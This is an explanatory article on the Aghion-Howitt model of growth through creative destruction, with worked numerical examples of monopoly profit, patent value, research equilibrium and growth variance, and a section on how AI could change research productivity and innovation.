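# The Aghion-Howitt model of growth through creative destruction, and what it says about AI and research

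## Growth from better products that replace older ones

The Aghion-Howitt model is a mathematical theory of long-run economic growth. The French economist Philippe Aghion and the Canadian economist Peter Howitt published it in *Econometrica* in 1992. In the model, growth comes from a sequence of innovations. Each one improves on the best existing product, earns its inventor a monopoly and ends the previous inventor's monopoly. Economists call this process creative destruction. They have since used the model to study patents, competition policy and research subsidies, and now use it to think about artificial intelligence (AI), which may change how firms do research.

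### What earlier growth theory left out

In *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, Aghion and Howitt (2023) describe the theory that was dominant when they were students, which Robert Solow published in 1956. In Solow's model, people save part of their income and invest it in capital, meaning machines and buildings. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, but all machines wear out at the same rate.

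Suppose that K machines produce √K units of output, people save a fifth of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. With 4 machines, output is 2, saving is 0.4 and wear is 0.2, so the stock of machines grows. With 16 machines, output is 4, and saving and wear are both 0.8, so growth stops. To get lasting growth, Solow added a term for technical progress that raises output every year, but he did not explain where that progress comes from.

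This was a large gap, because Solow's measurements in 1957 suggested that technical change matters more for growth than capital does. In the late 1980s Paul Romer and Robert Lucas built models in which growth could sustain itself, because knowledge or skill accumulated along with capital and kept the returns to capital from falling. But no firm in those models did research in the hope of gaining a monopoly.

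Part of the difficulty was that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of a design leaves no less of it for other firms. Under perfect competition, firms sell at the cost of making one more unit, and payments to labour and capital use up all the revenue, so nothing remains to pay for inventing the design. A theory in which firms pay for research therefore needs some monopoly profit and must fit that profit into a model of the whole economy. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' prize committee, credits the take-off of this literature to a 1977 framework by Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz in which many monopolists compete with one another.

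### From Schumpeter's phrase to a model

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described creative destruction as the driving force of capitalism. He was gloomy about capitalism's future because he expected successful innovators to turn into entrenched conglomerates that block the next innovation. He also thought that governments should hesitate to break up monopolies. His reasoning, as Howitt explained it to Pelletier and Sasseen (2026) in *Creative Destruction*, was that the prospect of a monopoly makes people invest in new products.

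For about fifty years the idea was expressed only in words. Klenow (2025), in *Sustained growth through creative destruction*, gives familiar examples such as cars replacing carriages and Netflix driving out the video-rental chain Blockbuster. By his account, shrinking and closing firms in the United States shed more than 30% of all jobs over five years, mostly because of competition within narrow industries. Yet output per person in rich countries has grown at a fairly steady 1–2% a year. Any model of creative destruction had to produce both this turnover among firms and steady growth in the whole economy.

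Aghion and Howitt began work on a model of growth through creative destruction in autumn 1987, when they had neighboring offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Aghion was a first-year assistant professor who worked on the theory of firms and markets. Howitt was a monetary economist on sabbatical from the University of Western Ontario, and he had planned to study unemployment. In *Peter Howitt*, the BBVA Foundation's profile for an earlier award that the two shared, Howitt recalls that their colleague Olivier Blanchard introduced them and suggested that they collaborate. He also says that one motive was statistical research in the 1980s, which was finding that short-run shocks to the economy had long-run effects, a pattern that random innovations would produce.

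The model draws mainly on the study of patent races, in which several firms spend money on research, one of them wins at random, and its success wipes out the value of what the others have. Economists had analysed such races one industry at a time. Aghion and Howitt put the race into general equilibrium, where wages, profits, research and output all adjust to one another. An early version, *A model of growth through creative destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1989), circulated as an MIT working paper three years before *Econometrica* published the article.

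In October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Aghion and Howitt half of the Nobel prize in economics. The other half went to Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who had studied why sustained growth began only with the Industrial Revolution. The Academy's *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025) gives the overall citation as "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the winners fully deserving but the wording too strong, since nobody has yet fully explained that kind of growth. That criticism seems fair, because the model takes as given several things that a full explanation would have to account for, including how hard research is and how large each advance is.

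### The parts of the model

The economy has one final good, which people consume. Firms make it from an intermediate good, for example a type of engine, according to

y = A·F(x)

where y is the output of the final good, x is the quantity of the intermediate good, and A is productivity, which measures the quality of the current version. A fixed number of unskilled workers also help to make the final good, so extra units of x add less and less. A common choice for F is x^α, with the curvature α between 0 and 1.

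Skilled workers can either manufacture the intermediate good, at one unit of output per unit of labour, or do research. If N is the total amount of skilled labour and n is the part that does research, then output of the intermediate good is x = N − n. Moving workers into research therefore reduces today's output.

Aghion and Howitt treat research success as random. They model it as a Poisson process, in which an event has the same chance of occurring at every moment, whatever has happened before. Innovations arrive at a rate of λn per year, where n is the amount of research labour and λ is research productivity, the yearly arrival rate per unit of that labour. Over a short time dt, the probability of an innovation is λn·dt (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013, *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*).

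In an economy with 100 units of skilled labour, 36 of them in research, and λ = 0.001, the arrival rate is 0.036 innovations a year, so the average wait between innovations is about 28 years (1/0.036 ≈ 28). The actual wait varies widely. There is a 30% chance that the next innovation comes within ten years, and a 17% chance that none comes in fifty. The process is also memoryless. If twenty years of research have produced nothing, the expected wait is still 28 years, because in the model failed attempts teach researchers nothing that brings success closer. This is unrealistic for many projects, but it keeps the mathematics simple, because the past matters only through the current level of A.

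Each innovation multiplies A by the step size γ, which is greater than 1. With γ = 1.5, productivity goes from 1 to 1.5, then to 2.25, then to 3.375. If F(x) = √x and 64 units of labour manufacture, output is 8 before the first innovation, 12 after it and 18 after the second. Output rises by the same proportion with each innovation and stays constant in between, but the time between innovations varies. Average growth in this example is about 1.5% a year. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's popular background to the award, reports similar growth for Sweden and the United Kingdom over the past two centuries.

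| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | skilled labour | 100 |
| n | research labour | 36 |
| x | intermediate good, equal to manufacturing labour | 64 |
| α | curvature of F(x) = x^α | 0.5 |
| λ | research productivity, per unit of labour per year | 0.001 |
| γ | step size | 1.5 |
| r | interest rate | 6% a year |
| A | productivity | 1 at the start |

The other numbers determine n once workers can choose freely between manufacturing and research. The interest rate r is constant because Aghion and Howitt assume that people care only about the discounted sum of what they consume, so r equals the rate at which they discount the future.

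Each innovator receives a patent that never expires. The patent stops others from making that version, but they can still study it and use what they learn to invent a better one. When the next innovation comes, the old firm's (the incumbent's) patent becomes worthless. One unit of labour makes one unit of either version, and the new version is 1.5 times as good, so the incumbent cannot win buyers back even by selling at cost. An innovation is therefore worth to its inventor the profit from a monopoly of unknown length, and that length depends on how much research other people do.

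In the basic model, outsiders do all the research. An outsider that succeeds gains the full value of a new monopoly. The incumbent would gain only the difference between the new monopoly and the one it already has, so research is never worth the cost to it. Kenneth Arrow had described this replacement effect in 1962. Because real incumbents do a great deal of research, Aghion and Howitt later revised the model.

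### Better products and additional products

Romer published a model of deliberate innovation in 1990, two years before the Aghion-Howitt article. In both models, firms do research to win a monopoly, and designs are non-rival. An innovation in Romer's model adds a new product alongside the old ones, which economists call horizontal innovation, while one in the Aghion-Howitt model improves a product and replaces the old version, which they call vertical innovation.

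A greater variety of tools can raise output even if no single tool gets better. Suppose firms make the final good from M kinds of tool, and output is proportional to the sum of x^α over all kinds, where x is the quantity of each. If a fixed total quantity K is spread evenly, each kind has x = K/M and the sum is M·(K/M)^α, which equals M^(1−α)·K^α. Output then rises with M even though K stays the same. With α = 0.5, going from 100 kinds of tool to 101 raises output by about 0.5%. The makers of the first 100 tools stay in business and keep earning money from their patents until the patents expire.

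Klenow calls theories of this type peaceful, because existing firms in them have little reason to shrink or close. Nobody in them has much reason to oppose innovation either. In the Aghion-Howitt model, each successful innovation destroys someone's profit, which helps explain why established firms lobby for barriers to entry. It also means a society may do too much research, since part of an innovator's reward is profit that used to belong to someone else.

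The evidence supports a mixture of new firms replacing old ones and existing firms improving. Across 159 American industries between 1988 and 2022, the committee found that labour productivity grew faster where more firms closed and more jobs disappeared. This is a correlation, and faster productivity growth could itself cause closures. The committee also cites estimates that attribute about a quarter of average productivity growth to firms entering and leaving the market, and the rest to continuing plants. The quarter is not a measure of creative destruction, because some of the improvement at continuing plants may come from taking business from rivals. But the estimates do suggest that a model in which only newcomers innovate leaves much out.

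Other economists built similar models in the same years. Paul Segerstrom, T. C. A. Anant and Elias Dinopoulos published one in 1990 to study trade. In it, firms in rich countries race to improve products, and production later moves to poorer countries with lower wages. Their article also covers a whole economy, so the popular background's description of the Aghion-Howitt model as the first of creative destruction in general equilibrium seems right only if one counts from 1987, when work on it began at MIT. In 1991 Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modeled an economy with very many products, each on its own quality ladder, where every new version is better than the last by a fixed factor. Some product is always improving, so the jumps average out and total output grows smoothly, whereas the 1992 Aghion-Howitt model has a single product and output grows unevenly. Leading firms in the Grossman-Helpman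 model also face tighter limits on price, because buyers will go back to the previous version if the new one is too expensive. According to Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, Grossman and Helpman were also the first to point out the parallels between quality ladders and Romer's growing variety.

### Where AI can enter

Howitt regards AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or the computer, on which people build many later products. He told Pelletier and Sasseen that such technologies can seem for a long time to only harm most people, and that the eventual benefits often come in ways nobody expected. The model has a narrower scope and only a few quantities, but AI could affect several of them.

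AI could raise λ by making each researcher more productive. If λ doubled in the example and 36 units of labour stayed in research, the average wait for an innovation would fall from 28 years to 14, and each monopoly would last half as long. In the basic model, more people would still choose research. Doubling λ doubles a researcher's chance of success but cuts the value of a monopoly by less than half, because innovators discount future profits for interest as well as for the risk of replacement. In the solution that Aghion and colleagues give, research labour in the example would rise from 36 units to 48.

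AI could also do some of the research done by skilled labour, n. The supply of skilled labour limits the speed of innovation. Even with all 100 units in research and none in manufacturing, the arrival rate would be only 0.1 a year, or one innovation a decade on average. Machines that do research could raise that limit, provided that the tasks left to people do not slow down the rest of the research.

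AI might instead shorten the life of monopoly profits without producing anything better. In the basic model, the patent blocks all copying. Suppose AI made it easy to reproduce a product without infringing the patent, and close copies arrived at a rate of 5% a year, in addition to the 3.6% yearly risk of replacement. The expected life of a monopoly would then fall from 28 years to under 12. Copying would lower prices for buyers immediately, but it would not raise A, and it would reduce the reward for the next innovation.

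AI might also change γ, by steering firms towards larger or smaller advances. Two steps of 1.2 raise productivity by 44%, less than the 50% from a single step of 1.5. An economy that used AI to innovate twice as often, but in steps of 1.2 instead of 1.5, would therefore grow more slowly than before.

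## Monopoly profit and the value of an innovation

Firms in the Aghion-Howitt model pay for research because a successful innovator can sell the intermediate good for more than it costs to make. The markup depends on how easily buyers can do without the good and, when the improvement is small, on how much better the new version is than the old one. The value of the innovation also depends on how long the profit lasts.

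### The price and the profit

The firms that make the final good are competitive. They buy the intermediate good until one more unit adds exactly as much output as it costs. When F(x) = x^α, output is A·x^α and one more unit adds αA·x^(α−1), so the monopolist can sell x units at the price

p = αA·x^(α−1)

with prices, wages and profits all in units of the final good. This is the monopolist's demand curve. In the example economy, where A = 1 and α = 0.5, 64 units sell at 0.0625 each. To sell 100 units the monopolist would have to cut the price to 0.05.

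Each unit takes one unit of labour, at the wage w, so the monopolist's profit is αA·x^α − w·x. It gains from expanding as long as an extra unit brings in more revenue than the wage, and it stops where α²A·x^(α−1) = w. The left side of that equation is α times the price, so

p = w/α

and the price is always the same multiple of the wage. With α = 0.5 the monopolist charges twice its cost. The profit on each unit is w/α − w, which makes the total

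π = ((1 − α)/α)·w·x

In the example, the wage is 0.03125, so the 64 units of manufacturing labour earn 2 units of output in total. The monopolist also earns 2, and the other 4 of the economy's 8 units go to the unskilled workers who make the final good.

A common measure of market power is the gap between price and cost as a share of price, (p − w)/p, which here equals 1 − α. When α is high, buyers respond strongly to price. At α = 0.9, a 1% price rise reduces the monopolist's sales by about 10%, and it can charge only 11% more than cost. At α = 0.5, the same rise reduces sales by about 2%.

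The curvature α also determines how much final-good firms spend on the intermediate good, so profit as a share of total output is α(1 − α). This share is largest at α = 0.5 and is 16% at both 0.2 and 0.8. But research competes with manufacturing for the same skilled labour, so the incentive to do research depends on the ratio of profit to wages. This ratio, (1 − α)/α, falls steadily from 4 at α = 0.2 to 0.25 at α = 0.8, which is why Aghion and colleagues find that a higher α always means less research.

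Suppose an innovation raises A from 1 to 1.5. If the wage stayed at 0.03125, the new monopolist would want 144 units of labour, but the economy has only 100. Competition for skilled labour therefore pushes the wage up. If 36 units stay in research, manufacturing still has 64, and buyers will pay 1.5 times as much for what those 64 produce. The price, the wage and the profit all rise by half, so the new monopolist earns 3, compared with its predecessor's 2. Because researchers' wages rise by the same factor as the profit, research is as attractive as it was before the innovation.

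### Large and small improvements

This calculation leaves out the previous version of the product. Its patent holder can still make it, and would sell it for as little as its cost, w, rather than sell nothing. Buyers need γ^(1/α) units of the old version to replace one unit of the new one, because multiplying x by that factor multiplies x^α by γ. They will therefore pay up to γ^(1/α)·w for each unit of the new version when the old one sells for w.

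With γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, this ceiling is 2.25w. The monopolist would choose to charge 2w, so competition from the old version doesn't affect its price. With γ = 1.2, the ceiling is 1.44w, and the monopolist has to charge that instead of 2w.

Economists call an innovation drastic if competition from the old product no longer limits the new product's price, and nondrastic if it does. The distinction goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which applied it to inventions that cut production costs. In the Aghion-Howitt model, an innovation is nondrastic when γ is below α^(−α). That threshold is 1.41 at α = 0.5 and 1.20 at α = 0.8. It never exceeds about 1.445, so the example's step of 1.5 would be drastic at any α.

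The markup depends on the step size only when the innovation is nondrastic. At α = 0.5, the monopolist can charge 10% more than cost with a step of 1.05 and 44% more with a step of 1.2. Steps of 1.5 and 3 are both drastic, and both lead to a markup of 100%. A larger drastic step still raises profit, because profit rises with A, but profit stays the same share of revenue.

These results depend on how buyers respond to price. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2014), in *The Schumpeterian Model*, analyze a version of the model with many products in which buyers spend a fixed amount on each one. Without competition, a monopolist would raise its price without limit, since it would earn the same revenue while making fewer units. Only the previous version of the product limits the price, so every innovation is in effect nondrastic. The monopolist charges γ times its cost, where γ is the size of the innovation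 step. Its profit is therefore a share 1 − 1/γ of its sales, which depends only on the step size and is a third when γ = 1.5.

### What a temporary monopoly is worth

The profit π lasts until somebody else innovates. Over a short time dt the patent holder collects π·dt and, with probability λn·dt, loses a patent worth V. An investor who put the same sum V in the bank would earn rV·dt. In equilibrium the two must pay equally well, so rV = π − λnV, and

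V = π/(r + λn)

The replacement risk λn works like an addition to the interest rate. A guaranteed payment of 1 in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. The monopoly survives for t years with probability e^(−λnt), so a unit of its profit in year t is worth e^(−(r+λn)t) today. In the example, investors discount monopoly profits at 9.6% a year instead of 6%. The next innovator will earn 3 a year, so its patent is worth 3/0.096, or about 31. If nobody could replace it, the patent would be worth 50.

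The expected life of a monopoly is 1/(λn), or 28 years in the example. The patent is worth only about ten years' profit, because later profits are discounted at the interest rate. About 85% of its value comes from the first twenty years, so a patent that expired after twenty years, instead of never, would be worth only about 15% less, provided that the pace of research stayed the same.

When monopolies are shorter, V falls as follows:

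| Expected life of the monopoly | Replacement risk λn, per year | V in years of profit, r = 0.06 | V in years of profit, r = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.05 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

At r = 0.07, cutting the expected life from 20 years to 5 reduces V by a little over half, and cutting it from 5 years to 1 reduces it by three quarters. When the expected life is short, V is close to the yearly profit times that life, and the interest rate has little effect. Raising r by one percentage point reduces V by 8% if the expected life is 20 years, but by less than 1% if it is one year. Lower interest rates would therefore do little to encourage research in an industry where products last a year.

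The n in the formula is the amount of research other people do after the innovator has won the patent. That amount depends on what they expect the next patent to be worth.

V is also an average over very different outcomes, and the model assumes that investors care only about the average. Arrow gave reasons to doubt this. People cannot fully insure against the failure of a research project, because full insurance would weaken their incentive to make it succeed. He therefore expected people to invest too little in risky research, though a large company can partly insure itself by running many projects. If Arrow was right, V overstates what a lone inventor would pay for the chance of a patent.

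### Why incumbents may leave research to others

Arrow also compared what an invention is worth to an existing monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose that yearly sales of a product are 100 minus its price, and that each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist would charge 80 and earn 400 a year. If an invention cuts the cost to 10, the most profitable price becomes 55, which is below the old cost, so the invention is drastic. It brings in 2,025 a year. The independent inventor gains all of this, while the monopolist gains only 1,625 because it was already earning 400. If the invention cuts the cost only to 50, the inventor gains 400 and the monopolist 225. Arrow proved that the monopolist always gains less.

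This replacement effect is the usual reason for expecting outsiders to do all the research in the basic Aghion-Howitt model. In the example, the incumbent's patent is worth 20.8 and the next one will be worth 31.25, so an incumbent that innovates gains 10.4, while an outsider gains 31.25. A unit of research labour costs 0.03125 a year and has a 0.001 chance a year of succeeding, so on average an outsider breaks even and an incumbent gets back a third of the wage.

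But Arrow's monopolist was the only firm that could invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly in a market open to new innovators should count as closer to competition. An incumbent that faces entry may lose its profit whether or not it does research, which can reverse the comparison, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982. One firm that owns both the old and new versions earns at least as much as two competing firms earn together, so an incumbent may have more to lose from entry than an entrant has to gain. Economists call this the efficiency effect.

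The next table compares the yearly gains when α = 0.5 and wages rise in proportion to A. Each column is scaled so that 100 is the profit of a firm that has the new version and can charge the full w/α.

| Who innovates | Drastic (γ = 1.5) | Nondrastic (γ = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| An entrant | 100 | 85 |
| The incumbent, if a rival would otherwise have made the same innovation | 100 | 100 |
| The incumbent, if nobody else would have made it | 33 | 29 |

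In the nondrastic case the entrant has to compete with the old version, so it can charge only 1.44w. It sells more at that price but earns 15% less than the full monopoly profit. An incumbent that innovates also owns the old version, so its nearest rival is two versions behind and the incumbent can charge 2w.

The efficiency effect is therefore stronger when the innovation is nondrastic and the incumbent's research displaces a rival's. When the innovation is drastic, the incumbent and the entrant can earn the same from it, and there is no efficiency effect. The replacement effect is stronger when the incumbent's research adds to everyone else's and so ends its current profit sooner. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when success is random and the innovation is drastic, the incumbent spends less on research than a challenger.

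Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, argues that research by an incumbent does not add to total research in the basic model. Anyone can hire researchers at the going wage, and the wage and the value of a patent together fix the total amount of research. If the incumbent hires one more researcher, some other firm hires one fewer, so the risk to the incumbent's present patent stays the same. The incumbent's expected gain from research therefore equals its cost, and it may do a lot of research or none without changing growth.

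Cozzi's argument removes a conflict with the evidence. He cites a study of patents from 1978 to 1991 in which firms that had already innovated in the same industry received 68% of patents in the United States, 70% in Germany and 39% in Italy. But his argument allows incumbents any share of research, so it does not explain why their share is usually large. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* offers a reason. If entry is free and the incumbent can commit to its research spending before anyone else, the replacement effect disappears and the incumbent invests more than any outsider. Its spending discourages entrants, so innovations arrive no faster overall. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, also conclude that most American productivity growth comes from incumbents, mainly through improvements to their own products.

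### Hiring skilled labour to slow down rivals

Cozzi's argument fails if the incumbent is large enough to affect the total amount of research. Aghion and Howitt (1992) also considered this case, treating it as a form of monopsony, the power of a large buyer over its market. Workers the incumbent employs in manufacturing cannot do research for its rivals.

In the example, one more unit of labour in the incumbent's factory means one unit less in research. This lowers the incumbent's yearly risk of losing its patent by 0.001. Since the patent is worth 20.8, the lower risk is worth about 0.021 a year, or two thirds of the wage. An extra unit of labour is therefore worth hiring if it adds at least 0.010 to revenue, the remaining third of the wage. Even the hundredth unit adds 0.025, so the incumbent would employ all the skilled labour in the economy and research would stop.

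The result is so extreme because the example has one product and one manufacturer for the whole economy. The basic model avoids it by assuming that the incumbent takes the amount of research as given. This assumption is reasonable when many industries share the same skilled workers, but less so when a few firms employ most of the specialists in a field.

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, study an incumbent that hires researchers rather than factory labour. The incumbent moves first and sets the wage. Potential entrants differ in research ability, and each enters only if its expected reward covers that wage, so a higher wage keeps out the weakest. A higher wage also raises the incumbent's cost per researcher, which is the usual reason for a large employer to hold pay down. The motive to deter entry is more likely to outweigh this cost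 when innovations are small, when entry is expensive, and when many potential entrants are close to breaking even. The incumbent's researchers innovate too, so growth falls in the model only if they are less productive at the incumbent than they would have been at the entrants that the wage kept out.

The tactic works best when the supply of researchers is hard to expand, as it seems to be in the United States. Using patent applications from 1970 to 2019, Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors estimate that a 1% rise in the average market value of patents in a field attracts only 0.14% more research labour to that field. The figure is 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards. They use the value of a patent as a proxy for what its inventors earn. This is a rough measure because many inventors receive a salary and a small share of the gains.

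Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also find that in industries where incumbents spend more on research, fewer new firms appear, incumbents last longer and productivity grows more slowly. These are correlations, and an industry that is hard to enter for some other reason could show the same pattern. But all three are stronger where the supply of researchers responds less to pay, which the theory predicts and a general barrier to entry would not obviously explain. This difference appears only when they measure the response of supply over short periods. Over a decade, new researchers have time to train in the field, so an incumbent cannot keep them scarce for that long.

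## Research equilibrium and the balanced growth path

A skilled worker in the Aghion-Howitt model can manufacture the intermediate good for a wage or do research for a chance of winning the next patent. In equilibrium, both pay the same on average. This condition determines how many people do research, and therefore how often innovations arrive and how fast the economy grows.

### The research arbitrage condition

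Suppose that k innovations have already happened. Manufacturing pays the current wage, w_k. Over a short time dt, a unit of research labour succeeds with probability λ·dt and wins the next patent, which is worth V_(k+1). Research therefore pays λV_(k+1) a year on average. If that were more than the wage, workers would leave manufacturing, and the wage there would rise because manufacturing labour had become scarcer. Workers stop moving when

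w_k = λV_(k+1)

which is the research arbitrage condition. The model's other main equation is N = n + x, since every skilled worker does one job or the other.

The next patent is worth the next monopolist's yearly profit divided by r + λn. Write m for that profit as a multiple of the wages the monopolist pays. When innovations are drastic, m = (1 − α)/α. When they are nondrastic, the monopolist charges γ^(1/α) times its cost, so m = γ^(1/α) − 1. In both cases the next monopolist earns m·w_(k+1)·x. If research labour stays the same, the next innovation raises the wage from w_k to γw_k, and w_k cancels from the condition:

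1 = λγm(N − n)/(r + λn)

Solving for n gives

n = (γmN − r/λ)/(1 + γm)

In the example economy, γ = 1.5, N = 100, r/λ = 60 and α = 0.5. These values give m = 1 and n = (150 − 60)/2.5 = 36.

Productivity A does not appear in the solution, so a rich economy and a poor one put the same amount of labour into research if their other parameters are the same.

The next table shows both sides of the condition in the example economy for several amounts of research labour, if everyone expects that amount to continue.

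| Research labour | Manufacturing wage | Average yearly reward from research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| 36 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

As research labour increases, the wage rises and the reward for research falls, so the two can be equal at only one amount of research labour. Economists call this a stationary equilibrium because research labour is the same after every innovation. If the reward were below the wage even with nobody in research, the stationary equilibrium would have no research and no growth.

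### Why expected research discourages research now

In their 1990 working paper, Aghion and Howitt emphasized that people may do less research now if they expect a lot of it later. If many people do research after the next innovation, the next monopoly will be short. There will also be fewer people available for manufacturing, so the next monopolist will have to pay higher wages and will produce and earn less.

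Suppose people in the example economy expect 46 units of research labour after the next innovation, instead of 36. The next monopolist's yearly risk of replacement rises from 3.6% to 4.6%, which alone would cut the value of its patent by 9%. The wage it pays rises by 9%, and its yearly profit falls from 3 to about 2.76, which alone would cut the patent's value by 8%. Together they reduce the value from 31.25 to 26.0.

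At that value, research pays 0.026 a year, less than the current wage of 0.031. Workers move back to manufacturing until the wage there falls to 0.026, which leaves only 7.5 units in research. An expected future increase of 10 units in research therefore reduces current research by more than 28 units.

For any expected future research labour n′, the amount of research labour now, n, satisfies

(100 − n)(100 − n′) = (60 + n′)²/2.25

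in this economy, as long as n is not negative. If people expect no research after the next innovation, 84 units do research now. If they expect 20, the answer is 64, and if they expect 48.1 or more, nobody does research now. Because n falls whenever n′ rises, only one value of n′ produces an equal n, and that is 36.

Research labour, n, does not depend on the past, so if a parameter changes permanently, n can move to its new stationary level immediately. This is a simplification, since real researchers need years of training.

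Aghion and colleagues also teach a simpler version of the model, in which a patent lasts for only one period. Future research then cannot reduce the value of today's patents, so it has no effect on research today.

### Cycles and the no-growth trap

Aghion and Howitt (1992) also considered equilibria in which research labour alternates between two levels. In such an equilibrium, people correctly expect a lot of research after every second innovation and little after the others.

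With α = 0.33 and the other numbers unchanged, research labour in the example economy can alternate between about 38 and 77 units. It is 77 when people expect the next monopolist to face only 38, because the patent then looks safe and worth pursuing, and 38 when they expect the next monopolist to face 77. The same economy has a stationary equilibrium with 60 units in research.

The economy grows more slowly in the cycle than in the stationary equilibrium, at 2.1% a year instead of 2.5%. The average wait for an innovation is about 26 years when research is low and 13 years when it is high, so the economy spends two thirds of its time in the slow phase. The phases vary in length because the waits are random, so an observer could easily mistake the cycle for ordinary bad luck.

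At α = 0.5, a cycle can trap the economy. Suppose people believe that 84 units will do research after the next innovation. That is more than 48.1, so nobody does research now. The belief is reasonable, because 84 units would do research then if people expected no research after the following innovation. But with nobody in research now, the next innovation never arrives and productivity never rises. Aghion and Howitt call this a no-growth trap. With the same technology and workers, the economy could instead have 36 units in research and grow steadily.

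The trap requires everyone to agree on what would happen after an innovation that never occurs, and the model doesn't explain how they would come to agree. Even a little research done for other reasons, for example by universities, would eventually end the stagnation, but the economy would fall back into it after one more innovation if people kept the same beliefs. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on the stationary equilibrium, as does most later work. The trap is still useful as an extreme case of how fear of obsolescence can reduce research.

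### Average growth and its variance

In a stationary equilibrium, output y is constant between innovations and each innovation multiplies it by γ. Over a short time dt, an innovation arrives with probability λn·dt. The expected logarithm of output at the end of that time is therefore

λn·dt·ln(γy) + (1 − λn·dt)·ln y = ln y + λn·ln γ·dt

so the average growth rate is

g = λn·ln γ

In the example economy this is 0.036 × 0.405, or about 1.5% a year.

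Actual growth varies around this average. The number of innovations in t years follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean and variance are both λnt. Each innovation adds ln γ to the logarithm of output, so the variance of growth over one year is

λn·(ln γ)²

In the example, the standard deviation of annual growth is 7.7 percentage points, about five times the average growth rate. Output does not change in most years. Over a century, an average of 3.6 innovations occur, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Output typically becomes about four times as large, but it only doubles with moderately bad luck and grows ninefold with moderately good luck.

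The variance also equals g·ln γ, so if two economies have the same average growth, the one with smaller, more frequent steps grows more smoothly.

Economists call this a balanced growth path, even though output moves in random steps, because the proportions of the economy do not change. Research labour stays at 36 units, and every innovation multiplies output, the wage, the monopolist's profit and the value of a patent by the same γ.

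Aghion and Howitt describe the logarithm of output as a random walk with drift. It moves by random amounts around an average rate of increase, and because nothing later reverses a lucky or unlucky move, the economy does not return to a fixed trend line. If two identical economies start together and one has an early innovation, that economy will be 50% richer, and the best forecast is that it will stay 50% ahead. Evidence of such permanent effects was one of Howitt's motives for the model.

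Average growth can also mean the growth of expected output, which is λn(γ − 1), or 1.8% a year in the example. This is higher than 1.5% because a few very lucky histories raise average output more than the average of its logarithm. The 1.5% figure is closer to what a typical economy would experience over a long period.

### A baseline economy

A 50% improvement every 28 years poorly describes most products. The next example uses a smaller step, γ = 1.3, with α = 0.5, r = 7% and λ = 0.2. Total skilled labour is N = 1, so n is the share of skilled labour in research. If all skilled workers did research, an innovation would arrive every five years on average.

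This step is nondrastic, so the monopolist can charge only 1.3² = 1.69 times its cost. Its profit is therefore 0.69 times its wage bill, and γm = 1.3 × 0.69 = 0.897. With r/λ = 0.35,

n = (0.897 − 0.35)/1.897 ≈ 0.29

About 29% of skilled labour does research. Innovations arrive at a rate of 0.058 a year, so a monopoly lasts about 17 years on average, and growth averages 0.058 × ln 1.3, or about 1.5% a year. The standard deviation of yearly growth is 6.3 percentage points. In a given decade, there is a 56% chance of no innovation, a 32% chance of exactly one and an 11% chance of more.

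The growth rate again matches the long-run record of Sweden and the United Kingdom, but the example is not a realistic picture of either country. Research in the example costs about 12% of the value of final output, while the United States spends between 3% and 4% of its output on research. Growth in Sweden and the United Kingdom was also far smoother than in the example.

If λ doubles permanently to 0.4, r/λ falls to 0.175 and n = (0.897 − 0.175)/1.897 ≈ 0.38. Innovations then arrive at a rate of 0.152 a year, a monopoly lasts only 6.6 years on average, and growth rises to 4.0%.

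To see why people do more research for a shorter monopoly, write π for the next monopolist's yearly profit. The average yearly reward from research is

λV = λπ/(r + λn) = π/(r/λ + n)

Doubling λ doubles a researcher's chance of success and, if research labour stayed the same, would also double the risk that a newer innovation replaces theirs. With an interest rate of zero, these two effects would cancel exactly, and 47% of skilled labour would do research at any λ. But people prefer money sooner, so having to wait for the profits makes a patent worth less. When innovations come quickly, a researcher waits less for a success and collects the profits over fewer years, so interest reduces the reward less.

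At the old research share of 29%, doubling λ would make research pay 38% more than manufacturing. Workers therefore move into research until the higher wage, smaller profits and greater risk of replacement remove the difference. In the new equilibrium, a patent is worth 2.5 years of a worker's current wage, down from 5, but success is twice as likely, so research again pays the same as manufacturing.

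Most of the extra growth does not depend on this movement of workers. If the share of skilled labour in research stayed at 29%, doubling λ would still double the number of innovations and raise growth from 1.5% to 3.0%. The additional researchers raise it further, to 4.0%. Manufacturing loses 13% of its labour to research, so output drops by about 7% when the change happens, and faster growth makes up for the loss in a little under three years on average.

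Research labour responds less to λ as λ rises. At λ = 0.1, only 10% of skilled labour does research, a monopoly lasts 96 years and growth is 0.3%. Doubling λ to 0.2 multiplies growth by more than five. Doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies growth by only 2.2, to 9.0%, with 43% of skilled labour in research and a monopoly lasting 2.9 years. Once r/λ is small, almost all further increases in growth come directly from λ rather than from more research labour.

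These figures compare economies in which λ is constant. When people expect λ to keep rising, they have to value a patent differently, because the risk of replacement grows during the patent's life.

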